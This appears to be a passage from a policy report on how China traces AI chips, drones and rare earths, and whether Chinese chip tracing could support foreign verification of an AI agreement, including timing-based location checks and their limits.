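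The regulator hadn't published the order, so it is unclear whether the regulator gave a security reason. Other parts of the government were also putting pressure on Nvidia at the time. *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (Chan, 2025) reported a preliminary finding, unrelated to tracking, that the company had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a networking firm.

In January 2026, Beijing let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The Chip Security Act was still before Congress at the time, and won its unanimous committee vote two months later. The Cyberspace Administration doesn't seem to have published any conclusion about backdoors in the H20.

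Officials may have raised the security complaint partly to push buyers towards Chinese chips, then relaxed it when they needed better hardware. Or Beijing may have taken the risk seriously but set strict rules for government work and looser ones for internet companies. The August notices fit the second explanation quite well, though both could be true. Either way, Beijing was willing to accept some exposure to an American supplier to get computing power, which makes it harder to treat the statements of July and August 2025 as an absolute principle.

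### What Beijing was objecting to

The regulator's words can be read in at least three ways. It could have been objecting to any tracking, to functions the manufacturer hides from the owner, or to functions a foreign power can use. These readings lead to different predictions about particular chips.

| Case | If the objection is to tracking | If it is to hidden functions | If it is to foreign control | What Chinese bodies have done |
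|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip that openly reports its position to Washington | Reject | Accept | Reject | Cited the proposal in the summons of Nvidia |
| Chinese chip with a hidden way around its own protections | No view | Reject | Accept | Ruled it out in the industry's chip standard |
| Chinese chip that openly reports its position to Beijing | Reject | Accept | Accept | Set no rule either way |

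The American chip is the most informative case. Congress would have ordered its location checks in a public law, so they would not have been hidden, but the Cyberspace Administration gave the lawmakers' proposal as its first reason for summoning Nvidia. Nvidia could therefore have fully disclosed such a feature and still been in trouble with the regulator.

Foreign control best explains China's security concerns about tracing features. It also fits the remedy proposed by the Ministry of State Security, which told people in sensitive posts to use chips that China controls. The ministry didn't tell them to look for chips without remote functions, and Huawei has continued to advertise remote attestation.

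The objection goes beyond foreign control, because the standard CSAC drew up for data-centre accelerators also forbids hidden ways into Chinese chips. A domestic manufacturer may not offer any physical or logical interface that bypasses the chip's protections to reach its internal storage.

An objection to all tracking is hard to reconcile with a national network that records the location of computing power, or with a city that collects a daily list of cards. But in those systems the operator does the reporting. An official could want companies to tell the government where their chips are and still oppose any chip that can transmit its own location, whoever receives it. None of the Chinese statements on the H20 settles whether that narrower objection applies, which is the most important question for an Ascend that reports to Beijing.

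### What China asks of its own chips

The rules for domestic products come from several bodies, and most were not written with tracing in mind.

Cybersecurity reviews do not use a fixed list of features. Officials judge whether a product affects national security, and nothing in Geopolitechs' description limits them to foreign goods. In practice, the attention has gone to American chip firms, including Micron and Intel. An officially backed association called for a review of Intel, but by July 2025 the government had not acted on the request.

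The "secure and reliable" evaluation, by contrast, lists products that government buyers can safely choose. The May 2026 list includes nine Chinese AI chips, identified by model, such as the Ascend 910. Each certificate covers every chip of that model, so it can't help anyone find a particular card.

CSAC's standard is much more specific. It requires a unique identifier, but a manufacturer can pass the test for it with a document or by running a command that displays the number. A number that the server's software reports is easy to fake, so this requirement would give only limited support for tracing.

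The recommended identity certificate is stronger because the tester requests it from the device itself and checks that it is valid. A ministry could use the same exchange to check a card remotely if the card was connected to a network and the manufacturer had followed the recommendation.

The standard also recommends, but doesn't require, secure start-up, in which the chip checks that its firmware is intact and comes from a genuine source, and stops or raises an alarm if the check fails. The rules for updates are compulsory. A chip must reject an update that fails the same kind of check, and it must refuse to go back to an older version. It must also detect certain faults, such as a loss of power or a broken link, and log them or raise an alarm, but the standard doesn't require it to send the log to anyone.

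The same document also applies China's rules on commercial cryptography. The chip's cryptographic functions must meet at least the first security level of GM/T 0008-2012, the Chinese test criteria for security chips. The tester asks for a certificate from the testing centre of the State Cryptography Administration, which regulates encryption. So a Chinese state body certifies the cryptography that any attestation would rely on. The standard doesn't give that body the keys or a connection to chips in use.

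Another standard covers the whole AI computing platform, meaning the servers and software companies use to build and run AI. The Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) (GB/T 45958-2025) on 1 August 2025, the day after the summons, and it took effect on 1 February 2026. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because the drafting committee had asked for public comments on a version in May 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023). Huawei is first on the list of drafters, which also includes two research institutes of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry.

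The platform standard calls for identity management, logs, security monitoring and audits. It assigns responsibilities to the companies that provide the platform, data, models and applications, but not to a regulator, so the records presumably stay with the platform's operator until an official asks for them. The standard has no separate heading for location or remote shutdown.

Trusted computing, a set of methods that let a machine check its own software, could eventually be used to restrict where a chip runs. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0*, a page for the company's Kunpeng server processors, calls for a move "from passive measurement to active control". Passive measurement means recording a fingerprint of each program for later checking, while active control means the machine can block a program that fails the check. It is a fairly short step from a processor that refuses to run unapproved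 software to one that refuses to run unless it is in an approved location, although Huawei doesn't propose that.

| Rule or evaluation | What it asks for | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity review | Whatever officials need to judge the risk | Cybersecurity Review Office |
| "Secure and reliable" evaluation | Certification of a product model | Government buyers |
| CSAC chip standard | Unique identifier; identity certificate and secure start-up recommended | The tester, then whoever the owner allows to check |
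| Cryptography certification | Approved cryptographic functions | The chipmaker, which shows the certificate to testers |
| AI platform standard | Identity management, logs, monitoring and audits | Presumably the platform's operator |
| Trusted computing, in Huawei's version | Checks on software, with the power to block it | Presumably the server's operator |

The CSAC document is an association's standard and the platform standard is a recommended national one, so neither binds a chipmaker by itself. A large buyer or a ministry could make either compulsory by writing it into a contract or regulation.

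### How much of a tracing system this provides

If Huawei followed all of CSAC's recommendations as well as its requirements, every new Ascend chip would have a verifiable identity and firmware that outsiders couldn't easily alter. These are probably the slowest parts of a tracing system to add, because some of them have to be built into the silicon. Officials would still need a register of owners, a server to query the chips and an order requiring companies to connect them.

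Huawei might then add a location check through a software update, by signing new firmware that answers timing requests from a trusted server. A data-centre operator could refuse to install the update, but one that installed it could not return to the old version, because the chip has to reject older firmware.

Whoever holds the signing key for a chip's firmware could also, in principle, issue an update that stops the chip from working. The Chinese standard therefore strengthens a power over sold chips similar to the one Chinese media accused Nvidia of having, although the Chinese government has authority over Huawei but not Nvidia.

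Signed updates and hardware keys are ordinary security measures that protect customers from thieves and hackers, so they don't mean that Beijing is quietly preparing to trace its chips. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, also lists hardware identity keys and trusted start-up for AI accelerators, though European regulators aren't trying to track every accelerator in Europe.

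The standard is also weak against the danger that most worries the Ministry of State Security. To look for hidden ways in, the tester scans the chip for interfaces and tries to get past their protections. That could find a debugging port left open, but it would be much less likely to find a circuit that does nothing until it receives a special signal, which is roughly what the ministry described.

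Huawei therefore can't provide the proof that *People's Daily* demanded from Nvidia, and neither can Nvidia. Even if Nvidia handed over design documents, firmware code and test reports, a suspicious official could still ask whether the chip matched them. Chinese buyers can worry less about an Ascend chip mainly because they trust Huawei, or at least the government that supervises it.

### The obstacle to a foreign reader

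None of these rules explicitly bans chips that respond to a foreign verifier. Sending a signed identity from an Ascend chip to an American server through a documented interface would not obviously breach CSAC's standard, since the signature doesn't expose the chip's internal storage. The legal obstacle is the broad discretion that cybersecurity law gives the authorities.

Suppose Huawei decided on its own to let an American agency check the location of its chips, perhaps to reassure foreign customers. The Ministry of State Security could press for a review, and the Cyberspace Administration could summon the company before the review began. State buyers would probably stop ordering at once. Huawei's lawyers could advise against the idea even without a specific prohibition.

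If China's leaders had agreed to the same feature in a treaty, a security review of it would be very unlikely, because Xi Jinping chairs the commission that approves reviews. The security ministry could still argue against the deal during negotiations, when its objections would count most. So the law makes it very difficult for a company to share tracing data with a foreign government but does little to stop the leadership from doing so.

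This is good evidence for the moderate refusal view. Supporters of the stepping-stone view can point to the keys and certificates as work already done, but the H20 case suggests that China's top leaders would have to approve sharing the results.

The Cyberspace Administration's handling of the dispute gives some support to the view that security reviews focus on paperwork. The agency was worried about functions inside a chip, but it asked the company to come in and bring documents.

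## How China traces drones, rare earths and batteries

China already requires tracing features in civilian drones. Since 1 May 2026, manufacturers have had to build them to report their identity and position to the government throughout each flight, and owners must not be able to turn the reporting off. For rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, China relies on companies to file monthly returns. Beijing could plausibly model its chip tracing on either system, because an AI chip can send messages, as a drone can, but is also a strategic good that only a few companies make, like a separated rare earth.

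### Drones that report on themselves

China began by tying each drone to a person. According to *China Compliance Sample*, a guide for software developers from the Chinese drone maker DJI, the country's flight regulations require anyone who has bought and activated a drone since 1 January 2024 to register it in their real name before flying it in mainland China. The drone won't take off normally until the registration is loaded onto it.

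Two mandatory national standards went further in May 2026. The first requires that a drone be unable to fly before activation or after deactivation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025). To activate a drone, the owner must submit proof of identity, the model and serial number, and the intended use, according to Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025). The second standard, GB 46750-2025, requires a drone to send its identity, location, speed and status at least once a second from the moment it is switched on.

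The drone sends this information by two routes, which China described to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026). It broadcasts unencrypted over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so that nearby consumer devices can pick up the signal, and it reports over a network to a central system. The broadcast also includes the controller's location, which should help the police find the pilot. A fixed receiver about the size of a small lunchbox can follow a drone more than 3 kilometres away in good conditions.

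The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) runs the central system. In December 2025, Qilu Evening News (2025) described a network route through the manufacturers' servers, which would pass the data on to the CAAC. In March 2026, the CAAC instead told manufacturers that drones must transmit directly to its own platform, according to LexisNexis' *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification* (2026). China's July paper for ICAO is less strict and lets the remote control or a cloud service send the message.

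A direct connection gives companies less opportunity to alter the data than data centres have with Xiamen's daily list of accelerator cards.

A third standard, GB 46860-2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives every drone a 20-character code identifying its manufacturer, model and serial number, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The code must appear on the drone and its packaging, and the drone must broadcast it. Hobbyists who assemble their own drones need codes too. MIIT will enforce the standard, and producers and importers have registration duties.

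### Why drones, and how well it works

Drones can endanger people within seconds. Qilu Evening News reported a blogger's claims that illegal flights in two southern provinces had reached nearly 10,000 metres, close to airliner routes. On the day of one such flight, close to 100 airline flights had passed through a circle 10 kilometres across near the launch site in Zhongshan. Investigators could use a paper register to find out who had bought the drone, but only if they could first work out which drone it was.

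The same case suggests that pilots can get around drone controls. DJI says its drones normally stay below 120 metres, and that pilots need approval to fly higher, which comes with a unique tracking code. The blogger said pilots had doctored images of these approvals to avoid being reported, and that approvals with different dates had the same code. A doctored image can't unlock a drone, so if the claims are true, the pilots must have got past the height limit some other way. These flights took place before the 2026 standards, but a pilot who can defeat a height limit may also be able to defeat a transmitter.

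It is too early to tell whether the new system has reduced illegal flying. By July 2026 more than 150 Chinese manufacturers had complied with the reporting standard, according to China's ICAO paper. Older drones have until 1 May 2029 to comply, and some can meet part of the requirements with an add-on module weighing less than 35 grams. Hobbyists can presumably leave the module off, although an inspector who saw a drone flying without a signal would know that something was wrong.

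Anyone near a drone, including a foreigner, can receive its broadcast. But China chose a different data format from the United States and Europe, so a receiver built for their formats may not be able to decode the message. Reports sent over the network go to the CAAC, and China's paper to ICAO describes the system but does not offer access to its data.

### The same drones abroad

China doesn't rely on these features to control drone exports. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced new limits, effective 18 November, that it said were meant to prevent the illegal use of drones for non-peaceful purposes. The ministry issued them jointly with Customs and the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department, according to Akin.

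Exporters need permission for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay in the air for three hours or more, according to Global Times' *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*. The controls also cover drone autopilots and some engines. An easier procedure applies to drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and stay steady in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. The exporter registers, files information before each shipment and receives an export certificate.

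Some exporters hold general licences, which cover repeated shipments. Global Times' *How China's drone export control adjustments help balance development and security* (2026), a commentary by an engineer at a Chinese research institute, explains that these exporters must report every six months on their use of the licence. The report lists the importer, end user, end use, transport route, port, model and quantity. All of this information comes from the exporter rather than from the drone itself.

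On 5 August 2026 Beijing ordered a strict individual review of every export to the United States of drones, key parts or related technology on its control list. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), an account by a Japanese body that advises on trade controls, interprets the order as ruling out general licences for these exports. The ministry presented the order as retaliation for American restrictions on Chinese goods, which include a bar on approving new foreign-made drones.

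The drone case is the closest parallel to an Ascend server in Malaysia. The drone industry had the technology for remote reporting, and Beijing was worried about foreign military users whom its own inspectors couldn't visit, but it still chose to rely on licences and exporters' reports. Likely reasons are that an army could remove the transmitter and that ordinary foreign buyers would distrust a drone that reported to Beijing, as they would a chip that did the same.

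### A monthly return for rare earths

MIIT had considered tracing rare earths since at least 2019, when it published a draft plan for compulsory package labels to help stop unauthorised production, according to Argus' *China plans tracking system to curb illegal RE mining* (2019). The legal basis is the State Council's rare earth regulations, *稀土管理条例*, which took effect on 1 October 2024 and require MIIT to build a tracing system with the authorities for natural resources, commerce, customs and tax.

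Companies that mine, separate, smelt, recycle or export rare earths must record where their products go and enter the information in the system. A company that doesn't do so honestly faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the problem, officials can order it to stop production and fine it up to 1 million yuan.

China's tracking system for rare earth magnets began operating in June 2025. Magnet makers had to submit their trading volumes and customers' names online, according to Jackson and Jin's *China increases scrutiny over rare earth magnets with new tracking system*. One of their sources said Beijing eventually wanted to track the whole production chain and crack down on smuggling, illegal mining and tax evasion. *Rare Earth Product Traceability System Mandated from June 1* (2025), a notice from the metals information company SMM, already lists everything from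 ore to finished magnets as within the system's scope.

Detailed operating rules took longer. MIIT's draft *稀土产品信息追溯管理办法*, opened for comment in February 2025, would require reports by the 10th of every month on each product's batch number, quantity, buyer, supplier, tax invoice, export licence and stock. At the end of August 2025, CISTEC noted that the ministry had not issued the final version. But separate MIIT rules on production quotas, already in force, set the same monthly deadline.

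The draft shows how officials could use paperwork to catch false reports. Suppose a separation plant reports selling 10 tonnes of an oxide to a magnet maker, which reports buying only 8. Officials could see the mismatch straight away, and the tax invoice would help them decide whom to visit. The two companies could agree on a false figure, but they would also need a false invoice, and their stocks and output would have to match it. A similar system for AI chips would compare Huawei's sales with its customers' purchases and the invoices for both. It would still miss the trader in Hangzhou if neither side recorded the sale.

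The draft makes labels on individual items optional. It encourages companies to apply, if they can, for a code for each unit they sell, on the principle of one item, one code. These codes are the nearest equivalent to a chip's unique identifier. An inspector could use one to match a drum of oxide to its entry in the system, but someone could peel the label off.

MIIT would hold the data and hire an outside organisation to run the system, and the other authorities would share their records with it. The draft keeps sensitive data from dual-use export licences out of the system and has no provision for a foreign government to see any of the data. If officials won't put some licensing data into a domestic database, they will probably be at least as careful about a list that shows where China's best AI chips are.

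Foreign companies have instead had to give information to Beijing, since the magnet makers' returns include customers' names. In July 2025 CISTEC also described official demands for confidential information, which raised fears that Chinese companies or officials would misuse foreign intellectual property. Chinese authorities were also asking for lists of staff so they could monitor rare earth experts and prevent leaks of knowledge, which labels and chips cannot trace.

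It is not known how much smuggling the system has stopped. In June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce invited any organisation or individual to report suspected violations of its export controls on strategic minerals, such as shipping without a licence or beyond its terms (MOFCOM, 2026). American senators also sought tips about smuggled Nvidia chips when they voted to reward whistleblowers.

### Reaching into other countries

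Beijing made its most ambitious attempt to follow a good abroad in October 2025. Under the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 61, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths on the ministry's list made up 0.1% or more of their value. The goods included magnets, some materials for coating chips, and parts containing them. A Dutch company selling such a part to South Korea for €5,000 would need a licence if it contained at least €5 worth of listed Chinese material.

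The ministry would also have reviewed case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing borrowed Washington's legal method for controlling products outside its borders. *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the rules closely resemble American ones, including the threshold for Chinese content and the claim to control goods made abroad.

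A magnet can't transmit data, so the Dutch company would have had to ask its suppliers where its materials came from. Mondaq (2025) expected manufacturers to need better records of each component's origin and value. The tracing would have been extensive, and private companies would have done nearly all of it at their own expense.

The rule for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but the ministry suspended it on 7 November, along with five other October announcements, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The suspension, which followed a meeting between Xi and Trump, came before anyone could see how well the rule would work. In November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing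 rules for seven rare earths were still in force in June 2026, according to S&P Global.

Clark Hill describes the suspension as part of an exchange in which the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule extending its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. So Beijing does make reciprocal deals on export controls. But such a deal is much easier to check than a shared tracing system, because exporters would quickly notice if either government brought its rule back, and neither has to let the other inspect its hardware.

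The October 2025 rules also covered equipment and technology for making lithium batteries, along with materials and equipment for their electrodes. Beijing suspended the rules on 7 November, the day before they were due to start. China had already added some battery cathode technology to its technology export catalogue in July 2025.

Some separate limits on graphite, a battery material, apply only to the United States. Beijing has suspended its stricter reviews of those exports until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), but other controls on graphite remain. Like the draft controls on AI, the battery rules focus mostly on the ability to make the product, so they are weak evidence about whether Beijing would trace a finished battery or chip to its user.

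### Which of these an AI chip resembles

The table compares drones and rare earths with AI chips. It leaves out batteries because the export rules reveal little about how China traces them.

| | Drones | Rare earths | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 3.28 million registered in 2025 | Batches of ore, powder, metal and magnets, mostly counted by weight | About 3.5 million shipped in China in 2025 by the five suppliers listed earlier |
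| Who holds them | Private owners and, in 2024, nearly 20,000 certified operators | A few state-approved mining and separation companies, then many manufacturers and traders | More than 7,000 computing providers, plus companies with private clusters |
| Can the good report for itself? | Yes, it has power, a radio and a way to find its position | No | Partly, as it can sign a message but needs the server's network connection |

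The number of units doesn't explain why China treats drones differently from AI chips. About as many AI chips ship in a year as there are drones on the register. The volume of data wouldn't be a problem either. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports a CAAC figure of 26,000 for the most drones in the air at one time in 2024. At one message a second each, those drones would send 26,000 messages a second, while 3.5 million chips reporting once a day would send about 40.

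The number of holders matters much more. Inspectors working fast enough to visit every computing provider once a year would need more than 450 years to see every registered drone. A drone can also be moved to another city within a day, while a rack of Ascend servers is heavy and needs a lot of power and cooling, so officials usually know which building to visit.

Officials can also learn more from a drone that stops reporting than from an accelerator that does. A drone has to fly to cause trouble, so people or radar may spot it, and its missing signal then makes it look suspicious. A smuggled accelerator can run out of sight in a private machine room. If it stopped reporting, officials would know that it was missing but not where to look.

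Rare earths are a better match in some respects. Few companies produce them, they are valuable enough to smuggle, and MIIT oversees them, as it does the national computing network. But rare earth oxide can't be identified once it is melted down, whereas a chip keeps its serial number and, if the manufacturer has followed the industry's recommendations, a certificate that is hard to forge. A ministry that copied the rare earth system for chips could therefore get more reliable records. It could ask Huawei and its customers for monthly reports that use the existing identifiers, and settle doubtful cases with signatures from the chips.

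This is probably the most likely form of chip tracing if Beijing decides it wants any. It would create the national list of chips that China currently lacks, and most chips would never need to contact the ministry. Tracing would rely mostly on paperwork, with a small role for the hardware.

Drones are still a useful precedent for the stepping-stone view. They show that Chinese regulators will order manufacturers to fit a tracing feature and a lock that stops the device working, and can do so quickly. The CAAC's reporting standard appeared on 31 October 2025 and took effect six months later. Chips would almost certainly take longer, because drones already had radios and positioning, and drone makers could add a module to older models.

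The dispute over Nvidia's H20 left open whether Beijing objects to any device that transmits its own location. The drone rules help answer this, since Beijing clearly doesn't object to civilian drones transmitting positions that anyone nearby can read. A general objection to such features therefore seems unlikely, although the Ministry of State Security might reasonably care more about the location of a large AI cluster than about that of a crop-spraying drone.

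The drone system would become the natural model for chips only if Beijing's reasons for tracing them changed. Its main worries now are waste, fraud and the loss of know-how, and officials can usually wait for a monthly report. If they came to see unsupervised AI training as an immediate danger to the public, as they do an unidentified drone near an airport, monthly reports would be too slow. They would then have a much stronger reason to require chips that report automatically and won't start without permission.

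## Could tracing built for Beijing also serve a foreign verifier?

A Chinese city that subsidises computing power has to watch for data centres that overstate how many cards they own, such as one that claims 10,000 and has 7,000. An American verifier would worry about data centres that understate the number. Tracing built for Beijing would tend to miss understatement, because monthly returns, a register and signed replies can all show that a listed chip exists, but not whether there are unlisted ones.

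Washington could still use China's records as a starting point, but it would also want information that Beijing has little reason to collect for itself, and some that Beijing would try hard to hide.

### What the verifier would need

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: making sure new chips go only to sites that the verifier monitors, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure monitored sites don't break the rules, for example by training a model larger than the agreement allows.

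To track new chips, the verifier needs to know how many each factory makes. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese firm TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for frontier AI chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. This reasoning applies better to Nvidia than to Huawei, which American rules cut off from TSMC. Huawei has to rely largely on Chinese factories, and a foreign verifier would need access to those factories or their production figures.

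Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large and visible ones. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding existing chips will become impossible before the other verification tasks do if dangerous models need less and less computing power.

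Checking compliance with a rule about what the chips may do also requires evidence of what they have done. A nuclear inspector can swab a wall for traces of uranium, but an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted calculation from a forbidden one, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. The verifier would have to collect the evidence while the chips were running, by measuring their power use and network traffic or by taking signed records from them. It could also rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. A cap on total computing power would need none of this, so any first deal would probably be a cap.

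### What Beijing would be showing

Foreign analysts already have a fair idea of how many chips China makes, from estimates such as IDC's. But these estimates don't show how many chips failed testing, or how many went to customers who don't talk to market researchers. The exact figures would help American officials decide whether to tighten controls on memory.

An inspector could even estimate Huawei's production from serial numbers, without asking for the figure. If Huawei numbered a year's chips in order from 1 and she read the numbers on 20 chosen at random, the highest might be 780,000. The highest of 20 random numbers tends to fall about a twentieth short of the total, so she would estimate 780,000 + 780,000/20, or about 819,000 chips. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production in much the same way during the Second World War. Huawei could prevent this by giving its chips random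 identifiers, which an inspector could still check against a list.

Military sites are a more difficult problem, because a more accurate count makes any omission more revealing. If factory records showed a million chips and the register listed 900,000, Washington would learn that Beijing was keeping the location of 100,000 secret. The two governments could agree on an allowance for military use, but then each would have to say how large an allowance it wanted. Chip design doesn't help here, because the other side wants to know the size of the secret share.

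The verifier doesn't need to be able to switch anything off, but four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a kill switch. Given its reaction to Nvidia's H20, Beijing would presumably reject any treaty that included one.

### Designs that give less away

Most work on reciprocal designs is about making a chip's reports believable to a government that doesn't trust its maker. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from the Chinese bloc and one from the American bloc, built to the same specification. Every output passes through both, and the device locks if they disagree. A hidden flaw in the Chinese processor would be useless without a matching flaw in the American one. Other countries could trust the device too, as long as they thought the two blocs weren't colluding.

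Beijing might not like the lock, because if a mismatch stopped the whole chip, an American processor could shut it down by deliberately giving wrong answers. A safer version would block only the signed report and let the chip keep calculating. The verifier would notice the missing report and could ask for a visit.

The two processors would also need a tamper-proof case that both sides trusted, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several cases from different blocs. As an illustration, they use a rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. For an Ascend 950DT at 250,000 yuan, the extra 5% would be 12,500 yuan, or 125 million yuan for a centre with 10,000 cards.

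The blocs could also build the cases for each other's chips, which would give each a strong motive to make a case the other couldn't open. The builder would have to stay away from the chips afterwards, or it could exploit any weakness it had left in the case.

The alternative is to design one component together. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security hardware, and Aarne and Petrie think governments could build on them. Reviewers from both sides would ask for the reason behind each design choice and be suspicious of any without a good one. Aarne and Petrie expect this to work better for software and processor logic than for the case, because the science of physical tamper-proofing is less developed.

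Even a sound design could be compromised during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, if somebody slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 doctored devices, it would be under 10%, and a cheat who needed only a handful might well take the risk. The chance of detection would be lower still if the tests failed to recognise some doctored devices.

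This oversight would reveal much of what Beijing wants to hide. If every new Ascend had to contain one jointly made component, the number of components China took would be close to the number of chips it made. That would help a verifier count new chips without entering Huawei's own factories.

A location report can name a country without giving coordinates. IETF (2026), a draft published through the body that sets internet standards, proposes a format in which one party judges the evidence and passes on only its conclusion, which can be a country code with a yes-or-no field for exclaves. According to the draft, the recipient seldom needs the latitude and longitude, which reveal private information, and often cares only about which country's law applies.

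The format leaves open who should judge the evidence. If Beijing judged it, Washington would still have to take Beijing's word for the result. American officials could judge it themselves only by seeing everything the yes-or-no answer was supposed to conceal. A jointly built machine could solve this by holding the measurements and releasing only the answer, provided both sides trusted it.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a "verification-only" arrangement, in which the chip never restricts its owner but can prove, when a government asks, what it has been doing. If the owner refused to provide proof, the other side would have to respond by ordinary means, such as sanctions. Beijing would find this much easier to accept than the design in *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for enforcing American export controls. In that design, the chip carries its own 5G radio and receives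 a short "lease" to keep working each time it passes a location check. If the leases stop arriving, the chip stops and resumes only after passing another check.

Their system also assumes that a licensed phone company, never the chip's owner, runs the 5G cell at each site. The company's records then confirm which cell the chip is using. That might be a reasonable safeguard against a smuggler in Malaysia, but the Chinese state controls the country's big carriers, so the government under suspicion would control the supposedly independent check.

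### Timing a chip from Wuhan

Timing checks rely on the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a question and gets the answer t milliseconds later, the signal's round trip was at most 200 × t kilometres, so the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 × t kilometres.

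Here is what that would mean for a server in Wuhan, in central China:

| Reply arrives after | Furthest distance by fibre | Furthest distance by radio | What the fibre figure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | The chip is in or near Wuhan |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | The chip is in mainland China, in any of dozens of cities |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip could be in Shanghai, Hong Kong or Taipei |

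A reply confirms that a chip is in the country when the whole circle of places it could have come from lies inside the border. For a server in Wuhan, a 5-millisecond reply is fast enough, because it places the chip within about 500 kilometres and the coast is farther away than that. At 10 milliseconds the circle includes Taipei, about 940 kilometres from Wuhan, so the reply can't show whether the chip is on the mainland or in Taiwan. A server in a border city would need a much faster reply to confirm the country.

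The same method can reveal too much when replies are fast. One reply within a millisecond puts the chip somewhere in a circle of about 31,400 square kilometres. If a second server 180 kilometres away also gets a reply that fast, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area of about 1,200 square kilometres. That is roughly the size of Hong Kong, and an analyst could search satellite pictures of it for a building with a lot of cooling equipment. More servers shrink the area further. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, gives recent methods a median error of less than 10 kilometres when there are enough well-placed servers.

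A government could limit this exposure by delaying its chips' replies. Delay can make a chip look further away but never nearer, so an operator could hold back every reply until 5 milliseconds had passed. The Wuhan server could then establish only that the chip was within 500 kilometres. Both governments could build the delay into the jointly designed component, so that neither had to trust the other's server to discard the more precise figure.

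Real networks often send data by longer routes than the formula assumes. IAPS describes data that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. With detours that long, a 5-millisecond limit would cover only chips within about 340 kilometres of the server. A chip 450 kilometres away would fail even if its declared location were correct. IAPS's rough trials with real network times suggest that a very strict limit could wrongly fail more than half of the chips tested.

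The servers would also have to be in China. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times further away. By the formula, a chip in Shanghai could be up to 35,600 kilometres from Seoul, which is further than any place on Earth. If each server reached chips within 340 kilometres, covering all of China would take at least 26 servers, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap. Fewer could be enough if they only had to cover the regions where data centres cluster.

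Beijing would then have two to three dozen foreign timing servers on its territory, and Washington would have to worry about tampering. IAPS warns that China's army could get physical access to the servers, and cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests putting the timing servers on satellites, which would be much harder to tamper with and would mean that Beijing did not have to host foreign servers.

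A small test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well timing works today. It used timing to check a rented cloud machine's position against its true location and 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The measurements were consistent with the true location and two of the false ones, and ruled out the other nine. Nobody in the test was trying to cheat.

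### What a fast reply can't prove

A fast reply limits how far away the answering device can be, but that device may not be the chip. The server identifies the chip only by its secret key, so it can't distinguish the chip from another device that holds the key or can quickly relay messages to and from the chip.

The simpler trick is the relay, which a subsidy cheat could also use. If the chip is at a secret site 250 kilometres from Wuhan and a computer in Wuhan forwards its messages over fibre, the detour adds about 2.5 milliseconds. The server can detect this delay only if the timing of honest replies normally varies by less than that.

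Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this problem on 5G networks. Each millisecond of slack in the time limit lets a cheat hide a relay about 100 kilometres long. On ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the time limit was about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of nearly 4,000 kilometres. With a tuned low-latency service, the gap fell to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres, and every reply from 300 kilometres away was caught. The simulation had one device on an otherwise idle cell, so a real data centre would probably do worse.

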